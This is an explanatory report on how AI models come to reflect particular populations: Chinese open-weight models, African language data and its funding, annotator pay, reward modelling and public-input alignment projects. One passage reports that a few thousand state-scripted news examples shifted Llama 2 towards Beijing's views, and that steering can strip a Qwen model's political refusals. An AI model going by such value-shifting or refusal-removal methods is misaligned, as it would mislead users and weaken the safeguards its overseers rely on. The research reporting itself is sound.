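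The two results are compatible if a model's views on each subject come from whoever writes most about it in a given language. Chinese state media supply much of the Chinese text about China's leaders, while English speakers supply much of the text about sex, marriage and punishment. If this explanation is right, the location of a company's headquarters would affect its model's views mainly on subjects where its government intervenes.

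### Why companies give weights away

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have released capable models that anyone can download. This loses them some sales of access but gains them developers who know their models, some of whom may later rent their computers or pay for their stronger closed models. For Alibaba, which sells cloud computing, this is probably worth a good deal. *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Qwen team counts more than 300,000 models that others have built on its releases. Open weights also reassure foreign customers who would not send their data to a Chinese company, because they can run the model on their own machines.

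The Chinese government has its own reasons to encourage this. Xi Jinping proposed an open-source AI community at the September 2026 summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to CKGSB Knowledge's *China’s AI push to the Global South* (2026). In Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua presents the models as affordable tools for less developed nations.

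In the investment rule, free weights remove the cost of a capable model for a poor population, but not the cost of adapting it. Population B, which has a hundred million users and little revenue, can have a good model as soon as somebody can pay for the computers to run it. Its users get medical explanations and help with code years before anyone would have built a model for them, but nobody chose the model's values with them in mind.

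Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for open models, in the year to July 2026, Guangming Online reports. In August, Zhang reported 3 billion downloads of Qwen in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. Unless the two reports count different things, they are consistent only if other developers account for about half of all downloads. Both reports are from Chinese state media, citing Hugging Face's data. Downloads are also a poor measure of how many users a model has, since one company's servers may download the same model thousands of times.

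South Korea has the most detailed national figures. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) reports that of the 1,845 models that accounts based there published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026, 49.3% used a Chinese base, 35.9% an American one and 14.9% a Korean one. The Chinese share was 1.2% in 2023. South Korea is rich and has its own developers, so cost alone is unlikely to explain the increase. However, many published models are experiments with few users.

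Government-backed projects give a rough idea of how far Chinese models have spread in other regions. CNAS finds Qwen in national projects in Southeast Asia (Singapore and Thailand), the Middle East and North Africa (Egypt and the Emirates), and sub-Saharan Africa (Uganda). The Chinese company 01.AI directly provided technical support for Kazakhstan's AlemLLM, which reportedly uses one of 01.AI's unpublished models as a base.

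### Whether the defaults travel

Some of China's controls apply only to a company's online service, not to a model that a developer abroad downloads. For example, the national standard has companies keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden material. The standard also covers filtering the training data and fine-tuning the model for safety. These change the model's weights, so they affect every downloaded copy.

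It is uncertain how much political restriction remains in the weights. Liu, Yu and colleagues could not separate the models' behavior from that of the services hosting them. The two small open-weight models they tested also refused more when a request concerned China, but one is American and the published average combines the two. Pan and Xu warn that foreign companies could unintentionally spread censorship by building on Chinese models. They mention concerns about GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists built on Qwen, but did not test such products.

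People often reply that anyone can retrain an open-weight model, and there is good evidence that a little training can change a model's defaults. When Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 6,400 examples of state-scripted Chinese news, its answers were more favourable to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80% of the time, Osmonbekov reports. After 64,000 examples, it described China as a democracy. Making a Chinese model less favourable to Beijing may take about as little training, but this experiment tested only the opposite change, on an old American model. According to *Refusal Steering* (2025), developers can also reduce a Qwen model's political refusals without retraining, while keeping nearly all of its safety refusals.

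However, removing a refusal doesn't restore facts that a developer filtered out of the training data, or change the model's views about family life. Those views may be harder to change, because some of a base model's values can survive further training, as happened with reward models built on Llama and Gemma. A developer also has to notice a problem before fixing it. Journalists soon notice when a chatbot won't discuss Tiananmen Square, but a slight bias towards a user's career over their parents is harder to notice because it looks like ordinary advice.

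For most users in Kampala or Cairo, a model's defaults on everyday questions probably matter more than its defaults on political ones, since people ask about their families more often than about Chinese dissidents. Choosing Llama over Qwen would avoid most of the refusals about China but probably wouldn't bring the family advice much closer to local values. To adapt that advice, a Ugandan team needs examples of advice that Ugandans consider good, in the languages they speak at home, and someone has to pay to collect them.

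## African languages and donor-funded data

The Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI built its two Sunflower models on Qwen 3, a Chinese base model. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma et al., 2025) reports that they understood most of Uganda's languages better than any other model at the time. It argues that leading developers start with the most widely spoken languages, which leaves gaps in a country with dozens of languages, and that working on one region at a time is more efficient. The number of speakers therefore affects which African languages are served first, but African languages still trail European languages with as many speakers.

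### As many speakers as German

Hausa has more than 90 million speakers across West Africa, according to Semafor's *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa* (2025), nearly as many as German. Most of them live in Nigeria, where national income is roughly $1,000 a head, which would give Hausa an economic footprint of about $90 billion. German's is $5,693 billion, and Bulgarian's is $101 billion. The Hausa estimate is probably too high, because Nigeria's Hausa-speaking north is poorer than the country as a whole.

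African languages also have very little text online. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) examines FineWeb2, a public collection of non-English web text. French accounts for 332 million of its documents, while all African languages together account for fewer than about 23 million, or less than 0.5% of the total. In *African languages for AI* (The Conversation, 2025), the researchers who lead African Next Voices, a large speech-recording project, blame decades of policy that favoured colonial languages in schools, media and government. They add that many African languages lack keyboards, fonts and spell-checkers, which raises the cost of producing text.

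How much data a language seems to have depends on who collected the data. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) describes a collection in which Amharic has about four times as much text as Swahili, and Hausa has about twice as much, but Swahili has nearly five times as many hours of speech as either. In FineWeb2, a web dataset, Swahili has the most text of 14 African languages that researchers often test together. Models also tend to do best in Swahili, as one would expect if their developers rely mostly on web data.

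The first widely used multilingual models already neglected African languages. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (Ranathunga and de Silva, 2022) examined languages with many speakers and an established role in institutions such as schools and government. African languages made up 51% of those missing from both Google's mBERT and Facebook's XLM-R. Of the smaller or less established languages that the two models did include, three-quarters were European and the rest were Asian. Languages whose speakers had a larger share of GDP also tended to have more Wikipedia articles, with a correlation of 0.56.

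### What the tests found

Azime and colleagues also report results on AfroBench-Lite, which tests models on seven tasks in 14 African languages, including Hausa, Yoruba, Swahili and Amharic. The table compares OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B.

| Task | GPT-4.1, English | GPT-4.1, African average | Gemma 3, English | Gemma 3, African average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising what a user wants | 87.8 | 84.4 | 79.6 | 55.2 |
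| Identifying a text's topic | 89.7 | 84.8 | 87.3 | 74.2 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 88.5 | 67.5 | 65.5 | 51.2 |
| Reading comprehension | 73.9 | 64.8 | 93.4 | 62.4 |
| General knowledge | 71.4 | 60.2 | 74.2 | 44.4 |
| Mathematics | 82.4 | 59.9 | 87.6 | 47.5 |
| Translation | 73.1 | 47.3 | 68.9 | 33.1 |
| Average | 81.0 | 67.0 | 79.5 | 52.6 |

The two models are nearly level in English, but GPT-4.1 leads by 14 points in the African languages. In the European games, open-weight models similarly fell furthest behind in languages such as Irish. The previous Gemma model of the same size averaged only 43.5 in the African languages, though its English average was slightly higher. Google therefore improved Gemma's performance in these languages considerably without making the model larger.

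Some of the scores look wrong. GPT-4.1 trailed Gemma by almost 20 points in English reading comprehension, and a Llama 4 model scored 11.2 on general knowledge in English, worse than guessing among four options. The scoring program probably misread some replies. Lugha-Llama, a model adapted for African languages, came last with 21.0, but it scored only 31.3 in English, so the same fault may have affected it.

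GPT-4.1 dates from early 2025, and the gap has probably narrowed since. GPT-5.4 scores about as well in Maltese as in English, which shows that a commercial model can do well in a language with little text. But there is no equivalent result for Hausa or Amharic. In 2026, the Masakhane African Languages Hub's *The value of inclusion of African Languages in AI* still described large drops in accuracy.

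The averages also hide wide differences between languages. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) had people rate translations from English by models including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Translations into Hausa scored 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5, while those into Fongbe, which about two million people speak, mainly in Benin, scored 1.0 to 2.2. The Hausa result casts doubt on the claim, which Semafor repeats from *Nature*, that ChatGPT recognises only 10% to 20% of requests in Hausa.

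The Hausa test also shows why developers need to pay human judges. Every automatic measure ranked Claude first, while the human raters preferred GPT-4o. A company that relied on the automatic scores could have chosen the model that Hausa speakers liked less.

Models do badly in Oromo, as they do in Fongbe, even though Oromo, an Ethiopian language, has roughly 40 million speakers. Azime and colleagues found that GPT-4o reliably replied in Swahili when addressed in it, but often failed to reply in Oromo or switched to English. Across the 14 languages, performance relative to English followed the amount of web text fairly closely, with a rank correlation of 0.85 for identifying topics and 0.64 for translation, though 14 languages are too few for a precise estimate. Amharic did well at topics but poorly at translation. Azime and colleagues suspect this is related to how models split its script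 into tokens, a problem that also raises prices.

### Finding the text

Before a developer can train a model on Fongbe text, a program has to find that text among billions of web pages. Commercial programs reliably identify only a few hundred of the world's more than 7,000 languages in writing, according to Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* Such a program in effect chooses the language ℓ with the highest value of

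P(text | ℓ) × P(ℓ),

where the first factor is how probable the text would be in that language, and the second is how common the program expects the language to be.

In one example, a text is 100 times more probable in a rare language than in English, at 0.01 against 0.0001. But the program also weights each language by its estimated share of all text, which is 40% for English and one in a million for the rare language. Multiplying the two numbers gives 0.00004 for English and 0.00000001 for the rare language, so the program labels the text as English.

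Making the program expect more of the rare language causes the opposite problem: it collects too many pages in other languages. Suppose the web contains 100 billion pages, of which 10,000 are in the rare language. The program finds 99% of those and mislabels only one in 10,000 of the other pages as the rare language. It collects 9,900 correct pages and about 10 million wrong ones, so only about one collected page in a thousand is in the rare language.

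To identify a text's language, Dent and colleagues propose using context, such as where the text appeared or what language the user chose earlier. On a Beninese radio station's page, half the comments might be in Fongbe and half in French. If the program used those proportions as its starting estimate, it would correctly label a Fongbe comment that was 100 times more probable in Fongbe than in French.

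Social media companies have this sort of context but little reason to use it. Dent and colleagues argue that once a platform shows it can recognise a language, users may expect it to moderate posts and detect abuse in that language too. This requires moderators, annotators, policy staff and legal work, which can cost more than recognising the language. In the investment rule, recognising the language adds to the adaptation cost but brings in little revenue. The paper offers no evidence from inside the companies, but its reasoning is plausible.

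Each language tool is also harder to build without the others. Speech recognition could turn radio archives into text, but developers need text to build it, and they need language identification to find that text. As a result, each group of developers waits for another to build its tool first. This matters less for Hausa and Swahili, which commercial translation services already support, than for the hundreds of languages they don't.

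### Who pays

Most of the money for breaking this deadlock comes from foundations, foreign governments and technology companies. The largest recent grant with a published amount is the Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025), which commits $4,998,785 over 40 months to an organization that grew out of Masakhane, a network of African language technology researchers. The grant's stated aim is to improve digital services for a billion people who mainly speak African languages, which is half a cent per person over the full term. The annual amount is about $1.5 million, not much more than Estonia spends on language resources for 1.4 million people.

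Masakhane's African Languages Hub funds smaller teams. iAfrica reports that in January 2026 the Hub opened a programme for 50 languages, including speech data for 18, with funding from the Gates Foundation, Google's charitable arm, the British government and a Canadian public agency. In its 2025 call, the Hub shortlisted 93 applicants from 22 countries and chose only four, according to The Sierra Leone Telegraph's *Masakhane Hub announces funding to bridge the AI gap*.

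Another programme, LINGUA Africa, spreads its money more widely. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* lists 26 projects that the company chose with the Gates Foundation, Google.org and the Hub, covering more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages. They include maternal health recordings in Uganda and legal help for women and girls in Malawi. Microsoft suggests a limit of $50,000 in cash and $50,000 in computing credits for each data project.

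African governments appear to pay much less. Azime and colleagues count 12 African countries, out of 54, that have a national AI policy, and a policy may not include a budget. Most respondents to their online questionnaire saw government support as minimal or unclear, though these respondents may not be typical. Governments do contribute indirectly. Public universities in Kenya and South Africa led the recording for African Next Voices, and the South African team used text from a government magazine.

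### What an hour of speech costs

The BBC's *Lost in translation* reports that African Next Voices recorded 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages over two years with a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation. The grant works out to about $244 per hour, or $122,000 per language, but the full cost was higher because Meta also contributed. The table compares the project's work in Kenya and South Africa with WAXAL, a collection that Google organised with African partners.

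| | Kenya | South Africa | WAXAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of speech | 3,005 | About 3,000 | Over 14,100, of which about 2,340 transcribed |
| Languages | 5 | 7 | 27 |
| Main funder | Gates Foundation | Gates Foundation and Meta | Google |
| Terms | Open licence, with an access form | Open licence | Openly released, owned by African partners |

The recordings are cheap. *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kenyan speakers received about $16 for each hour of speech that passed the checks, which is less than 7% of the project's average cost per hour. Their pay for all 3,005 hours comes to about $48,000. Much of the rest of the work is transcribing and checking the speech, recruiting people and building software. Transcribers received $38 an hour and reviewers $27.

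Pay differs between projects. A Kenyan volunteer had to record 800 to 1,000 sentences to produce an hour of usable read speech, and earned about 2 cents per sentence. *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a smaller Nigerian project, paid $15 for about 250 sentences, or 6 cents each, and 50 cents for each sentence translated.

The data greatly improves speech recognition. *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on the South African recordings cut a widely used OpenAI model's error rate in Setswana from 223% to 13%. (The rate can exceed 100% because the model adds words nobody spoke.) *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) reports that a related model still got about half the words wrong after training, averaged over 19 languages, so some languages need much more work.

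Extra training data helps some languages more than others. When Marivate and colleagues increased the training data from 150 to 250 hours, the error rate fell from 17.4% to 12.7% in Xitsonga, but only from 23.0% to 22.8% in isiZulu. At the project's average cost, those extra 100 hours would cost about $24,000 per language. The money for isiZulu might have been better spent on another language, although training for longer could change the result.

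These costs are small compared with the hypothetical $3 million adaptation. At $122,000 per language, speech data for Hausa would cost about a seventh of a cent per speaker. Companies' reluctance to pay even this much makes sense if they expect little revenue and anyone can use the data. Meta is a partial exception, and it has a reason to share the cost because it can use the data itself. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes Meta's support for African Next Voices and for new recordings in 11 other African languages, alongside the company's own speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages.

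### Safety and values

Better speech recognition gives people access to a model in their language, but it doesn't make the model's replies safe. Developers do most of their safety research in English, and they can't assume that safeguards work as reliably in languages a model handles less well. Azime and colleagues warn that testers who rely on machine translation may miss problems in the languages that machines translate worst. They call 15 languages, including Hausa, Yoruba, Swahili and Amharic, "fully ready" for safety tests, meaning that there are enough data and tools to run the tests, not that models have passed them. The Masakhane Hub is most worried about health care, where a clinic might get sound guidance in English and misleading guidance in isiZulu.

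There is even less evidence on values. None of the seven tasks in AfroBench-Lite requires a model to make a value judgement. The closest evidence is an older finding by Atari and colleagues that Ethiopians' answers were among the furthest from GPT-3.5's. The latest completed wave of the World Values Survey included Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, so researchers could put its questions to current models in Hausa, Amharic or Swahili. They would have to separate Nigerians' answers by language or religion, because most Hausa speakers are Muslim and most Igbo speakers are Christian.

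The new recordings do little to fill this gap because, like Indian users' chats, they are a better source of data on language than on values. About 40% of the Kenyan data was meant to be about farming and food, and the prompts were designed to get people talking.

The speakers may also be unrepresentative. In Kenya, 64% had been to college or university, and about two-thirds of those who gave their age were under 30. This hardly matters for recognising words, but it would matter if the same network of contributors judged advice about ageing parents.

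Collecting such judgements need not cost more than collecting speech. If a project paid people a dollar to compare two answers, twice the Nigerian rate for translating a sentence, 100,000 comparisons would cost $100,000 before recruitment and checking. The Kenyan project's 4,677 speakers and network of local recruiters suggest that African institutions could organise the work, but donors would have to choose to fund it.

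### Who controls the recordings

Both the Kenyan and South African teams chose a licence that lets anyone use the recordings, including commercially, as long as they credit the source. This helps a start-up in Nairobi, but it equally helps a foreign company that pays nothing back. The teams also ask users not to clone voices or carry out surveillance, among other things, but the licence doesn't allow extra legal restrictions, so it is unclear how they could enforce these requests.

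Marivate and colleagues acknowledge that open licences can weaken a community's control, and describe two African alternatives. The Nwulite Obodo licence sets different terms for users in Africa and other developing countries than for users elsewhere, so that communities can ask richer users to share the benefits. The Esethu licence reinvests revenue in collecting more data and employing local people. One collection under the Esethu licence has nine hours of isiXhosa speech, but a company has little reason to pay for it when about 504 hours of isiXhosa can be downloaded from the South African project for free. Donors who insist on open data can therefore make it harder for a community to sell its own.

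Google's African partners own the WAXAL data they collected, but they share a commitment to making it public. Diack and colleagues present ownership as a way to help local institutions lead later research, but this arrangement gives those institutions less bargaining power than a licence that lets them refuse a buyer.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has kept control of its recordings. It gathered about 300 hours of Māori speech from volunteers to build its own speech recogniser, and turned down outside companies that wanted the data. Its licence treats the broadcaster as a guardian of the data that may share it for purposes that benefit Māori. Speakers may wait longer for global products that work well in their language, but they avoid paying a foreign company for a service built on recordings they gave away.

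Some communities may not want outsiders' software to process their language. A program that identifies and transcribes a language can help a farmer diagnose a sick plant, but it can also help a government monitor private conversations. Dent and colleagues accept that better language identification can conflict with privacy, and say that nobody has to build it for communities that object. Some Kenyan contributors were uneasy about giving even a phone number or identity document, which the project needed to pay them.

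Te Hiku Media works closely with the community whose speech data it holds. No single organisation could speak for 90 million Hausa speakers, who live in several countries and would disagree about which uses to allow.

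## Who is asked what a good answer is

Much preference data comes from paid workers who compare replies written by a model. Suppose a user asks whether to turn down a job abroad to look after her ageing parents, and the model writes two replies. Reply A starts from her duty to her parents, and reply B from her right to choose. An annotator reads both and picks one. The developer collects many thousands of such choices and uses them to train a reward model, which gives any reply a score. In the usual method, the predicted chance that people prefer A depends on the difference between the two scores:

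P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The developer then has the chatbot answer many new questions, scores its replies with the reward model, and adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers can also train the chatbot directly on the chosen and rejected replies, without a reward model.

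### How pooling erases a smaller group

Suppose 70% of the annotators belong to a group whose members all choose reply A, and 30% to a group whose members all choose reply B. From the pooled choices, the reward model learns that A wins 70% of the time and scores A 0.85 higher than B, which accurately summarizes the annotators. The chatbot is then trained to get high scores, so without any constraint on that training, it would give reply A every time.

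Developers do hold it back, by penalising the chatbot for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If it started out giving the two replies equally often, then after training

odds of A to B = (70 ÷ 30)^(1/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 1, the chatbot gives reply A 70% of the time. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the odds are about 4,800 to 1 and the smaller group's view has practically vanished. Liu and colleagues' small models exaggerated majorities in a similar but milder way.

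A stronger penalty would not solve the problem. A chatbot that gave A 70% of the time would do so at random, regardless of who was asking. If users split the same way as the annotators, 42% of them would get the reply they did not want, compared with 30% if everyone got A. To serve both groups, the developer has to know which group each annotator and user belongs to.

### Who does the comparing

Companies disclose little about their annotators. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic no credit for disclosing who supplies its new human data, what instructions they receive, where the workers live or what they earn. Anthropic told the Stanford researchers that details of its suppliers were proprietary. According to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), workers hired through several platforms choose between replies, rate them for qualities such as accuracy and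 harmlessness, and try to provoke unsafe behaviour. One supplier, Surge AI, is publicly known because Huang, Liao and colleagues named it in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). They recruited American raters through it and paid them at least $15.50 an hour, then California's minimum wage.

AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* covers 3,988 open roles advertised with an hourly rate on 4 December 2026. For work in English, the median rate ranged from $12 on one platform to $160 on another. For law, medicine and finance, it ranged from $12 to $300, partly because the platforms hire in different countries. Workers can earn less than these rates imply. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union report on American data workers, describes unpaid training and time spent waiting for tasks. Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) reports that Kenyans still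 do underpaid work for AI training, and that some have formed a Data Labelers Association.

According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), the supplier Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. One worker, called Katya in the article, wrote ideal answers to sample questions and detailed criteria for judging other answers. Her managers never told her whose model she was training. On her next project she rated conversations in which people in Malaysia and Vietnam seemed to be practising English. She followed set criteria, including whether the chatbot's tone was appropriate.

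A fluent reader can compare two replies to an everyday question in a few minutes. At five minutes each, 100,000 comparisons take about 8,300 hours, which would cost $100,000 at $12 an hour and $1.3 million at $160. A company has to pay the higher rate for a surgeon's judgement, but for everyday advice in English it can hire any fluent reader with an internet connection. It therefore has a reason to recruit in countries where other jobs pay less, and little reason to look for people who resemble its users unless customers notice the difference.

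Hiring annotators in Kenya doesn't necessarily give a model Kenyan values. An annotator in Nairobi may believe that a daughter should stay with her parents. But if she is instructed to prefer replies that respect the user's independence, she will choose the reply that leaves the decision to the daughter, because a reviewer may otherwise reject her work. Her choice then reflects the values of whoever wrote the instructions. If the instructions are vague, she may guess what the client wants, particularly if she could lose her job over poor ratings. Her own values can still affect close calls, but outsiders cannot tell how often without seeing the instructions.

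Some comparisons involve no annotator. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution, a written statement of how Claude should behave, to generate training data that includes rankings of replies. The rankings then depend on the company's text and how a model interprets it.

### Projects that asked more widely

Several projects have asked a broader public. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings from online workers around the world. Zhang, Milli and colleagues did a larger study for Meta, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), and released the Community Alignment dataset. Huang and colleagues, from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, trained a model on principles that Americans had proposed. The Collective Intelligence Project also runs Global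 Dialogues, a series of online discussions that it summarises in *How the World Lives with AI*. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared people's judgements with the company's Model Spec.

| Project | Participants | What they did | Reported change to a released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | Talked to models in English and scored the replies | None |
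| Community Alignment | 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, plus annotators in the same countries | Chose between replies, mostly in their own languages | None |
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 American adults | Proposed principles and voted on them | One principle in Claude 3 |
| Global Dialogues | About 1,000 people per round, from over 70 countries | Discussed AI and voted, in seven languages | Influence claimed, but no model named |
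| Collective alignment | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked four replies and explained their choices | Some changes to the Model Spec |

PRISM gave its participants no instructions about what makes a good reply. They chose their own topics, and the researchers encouraged them to raise some that touched on their values or divided their communities. Up to four of 21 models answered, and participants scored each reply. The models' ranking depended on who scored them. A small Llama model fell seven places when only scores from participants in Asia counted, and a small Mistral model rose seven when only scores from those in Africa did.

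Kirk and colleagues also simulated panels of 100 people choosing one model for everybody. Panels made up only of men tended to choose models that suited other people less well. Panels of white Americans did slightly better for the average American than representative panels did, but worse for Americans who were not white. Even the best choice for the American sample was people's favourite only 45% of the time when they saw it beside up to three other models.

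Participants rated the importance of value alignment at 54 out of 100 on average, with wide disagreement, compared with 86 to 89 for factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness. The sample was more white, Western and educated than the world's population, and everyone spoke English.

Community Alignment addresses a problem that better recruitment cannot fix, which is that people can only choose among the replies they are shown. If someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss", one reader may want a reply that draws on faith and another a secular one, but their choices won't reveal this if every reply is secular. Zhang and colleagues therefore showed nationally representative samples two replies expressing opposed values, plus a balanced one and one from Llama. Preferences varied widely within every country. All 21 models leaned towards secular and self-expression values in English, and only 41%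 of participants' scores fell within the models' range. Some models gave more traditional replies in Hindi.

When a model wrote four replies separately, on average only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values. When Zhang and colleagues asked for four replies representing "diverse values" in a single prompt, the figure rose to 60%. The lack of variety in separately written replies may explain why Bhatia and colleagues found that ordinary preference data barely changed a model's values. Asking for diverse replies in one prompt costs almost nothing, and Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons, which any developer can download.

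### What Americans wrote for Claude

In Collective Constitutional AI, participants submitted 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave. The researchers removed duplicates and unusable entries, which left 275, and software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. Each statement's score was

share of the first group that agreed × share of the second group that agreed.

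If everyone in a group making up 70% of participants supported a statement and everyone in the other 30% rejected it, the statement would score 0 despite majority support. A statement that 90% of the first group and 85% of the second supported would score 0.77, above the cut-off of about 0.72. The rule stops a majority from imposing a principle on a minority, but it leaves out whatever the groups disagree about. If they disagreed about whether duty to parents comes before a career, no principle on the subject would qualify, and the model's values on it would come from the rest of its training.

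Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and an otherwise identical one on Anthropic's. About half the ideas in the two sets of principles overlapped, but the public put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested and did equally well in mathematics. But its answers to opinion questions were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans of every political leaning, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. Participants may have wanted this, since people can want an AI to be impartial on subjects where they take sides themselves. Matching survey answers is therefore an incomplete measure of value alignment.

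Anthropic did not sell the experimental model, but in March 2024 it added one principle from the exercise to Claude 3, that the model should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic reports that the addition reduced stereotype bias. The company has since replaced its list of principles with a longer document that explains the reasons for them, so the public's contribution is hard to trace in current models.

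### What the global surveys can show

*How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025) explains that each round of Global Dialogues recruits people in proportion to the population of their region. Participants spend about 30 minutes answering open questions and voting on one another's responses, which software translates. In 2025, 87% feared that children would become emotionally dependent on AI, though 81% saw AI as a valuable educational tool.

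The organisers' reports are inconsistent on some points. *How the World Lives with AI* counts more than 6,000 people in seven rounds, while the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* counts over 10,000 in six. Each round had about 1,000 people, so the lower figure is more plausible. *Democracy and AI* also reports that 58% think AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives, but *How the World Lives with AI* gives 37% for that question and 58% for one about trust. The published data are therefore a better starting point than the summaries for anyone using the results.

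The organisers say that Meta, the AI company Cohere, and the British and American AI safety institutes have used the findings. They also say that tests built with their software influenced how companies tuned and released models, but they give no example that an outsider could check.

A global sample of 1,000 people is also too small to guide adaptation for most countries. If it were split by population, Iceland would get a twentieth of a person and Estonia about a sixth. India would get more than 170 people, enough to estimate a rough national average but not to compare its castes, faiths and languages.

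OpenAI's participants agreed about 80% of the time with a model that ranked the same replies by applying the company's rules, the Model Spec. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. The study is better evidence about the rules than about cultural differences, because about a third of participants lived in the United States and all had to read English. OpenAI acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone, and suggests future work could define several.

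### What a panel for one country would cost

A representative panel for one country would be fairly cheap. PRISM paid £9 an hour for a task that averaged 70 minutes, or £10.50 per person, and each person rated about 18 sets of replies. Zhang and colleagues surveyed about 3,000 people per country. The estimate below uses PRISM's pay per person and Zhang and colleagues' sample size, at $1.30 to the pound. Its other figures are assumptions.

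| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' pay | 3,000 people at $13.65 | $41,000 |
| Recruitment company's fee | A third of the pay | $14,000 |
| Reaching people who are not online | 600 visits at an extra $50 | $30,000 |
| Writing and translating questions and contrasting replies | Two people for three months | $50,000 |
| Checking and analysis | One researcher for six months | $60,000 |
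| Total | | $195,000 |

The panel would produce about 54,000 rated sets of replies, slightly more than Community Alignment's average of 47,000 comparisons per country. With 10,000 people, the total cost would be about $390,000. Volunteers like Iceland's would cost even less, and experts like IndQA's would know local customs better, but neither group represents the public.

The total is 6.5% of the hypothetical $3 million adaptation. It is more than the $122,000 that African Next Voices spent per language on speech recordings, and less than 1% of the $30 million that Apertus's computing might have cost. A developer would also have to pay for training, testing and legal work, but could reuse the preference data for several generations of models, because most people's views on family duty change slowly.

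A panel of a given size costs roughly the same in a large country as in a small one, so it would cost about 50 cents per person in Iceland and a third of a cent in Kenya. In the invented population C, one year's gain from adapting the model ($240,000) would cover the panel but not the rest of the adaptation. Cost alone therefore doesn't explain why such panels are rare, and developers probably expect little return from them.

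### Objections to asking the public

One objection is that people give shallow answers to questions they have hardly considered. OpenAI acknowledges that its participants judged replies in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. Kirk and colleagues add that people may prefer things that harm them, such as a chatbot that pretends to be human. The Collective Intelligence Project replies that Global Dialogues shows participants trade-offs and other people's views before collecting their judgements. Half an hour is short for that, especially on a question such as whether AI should ever override the authorities. The objection is weaker for questions many people have thought about for years, such as those about ageing parents. A panel can help by asking about concrete cases instead of general principles.

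*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that Collective Constitutional AI involves a kind of majority rule, though it considers a written constitution easier for the public to debate than annotators' opaque choices. Huang and colleagues chose their scoring rule to guard against a "tyranny of the majority". The rule protects the smaller of the two groups, but not a minority that the software fails to identify as a group. If a religious community made up 5% of one group, that group could reach 95% agreement on a principle that every member of the community rejected. A national panel could avoid this by defining the groups in advance and recruiting extra people from the smallest ones.

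The most serious objection is that companies consult people without giving them any power. Participants in OpenAI's study did not see the final proposals, and the company's internal review decided which to adopt. OpenAI also warns that public input is less likely to change its highest-level rules. Kirk and colleagues describe participation in their own project as "thin", because the people whose feedback improves models do not usually share in the profits. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*, the project's partner organisations, including AI companies, can submit their own questions, so participants only partly control the agenda.

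The Collective Intelligence Project turns public views into tests that governments can use when they buy AI. In India it has worked with Karya and Microsoft Research on a set of more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages, with over 100,000 human evaluations. A health ministry that refused to buy any model below a certain score would give those evaluators influence over what companies build, but without such a requirement, developers can ignore the results.

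## How the cases compare and whether the early order lasts

Populations have gotten AI adapted to them through large markets, government contracts, volunteer work and donor grants. The table compares nine cases. Its last column separates performance in a language, knowledge of a culture and value alignment, because funding has not improved all three equally.

| Case | Users | Revenue | Data | Outside money | Who chose the values | What people obtained |
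|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese speakers | Half a million speakers | Tiny in total | Little web text, but an archive of official translations | EU grants and computing time | Model companies | Performance equal to English from the best commercial model |
| India | Over 100 million a week on ChatGPT | About 1% of AI app revenue | Many conversations, little Hindi web text | IndiaAI Mission | Companies, with Indian experts writing tests | Some performance and knowledge |
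| Iceland | 400,000 people | High per person, small in total | Volunteers' corrections | Volunteers' unpaid time | OpenAI | Performance |
| Emirates | 11 million residents | Large state contracts | Arabic text, less in the local dialect | Investment and a data-centre site | Government, within OpenAI's limits | Government tools; delivery of the tuned ChatGPT unconfirmed |
| Estonia | Nearly 20,000 students | Small | Curriculum and teaching methods | State and private partners | School programme, within OpenAI's limits | Knowledge of the curriculum; effect on learning unknown |
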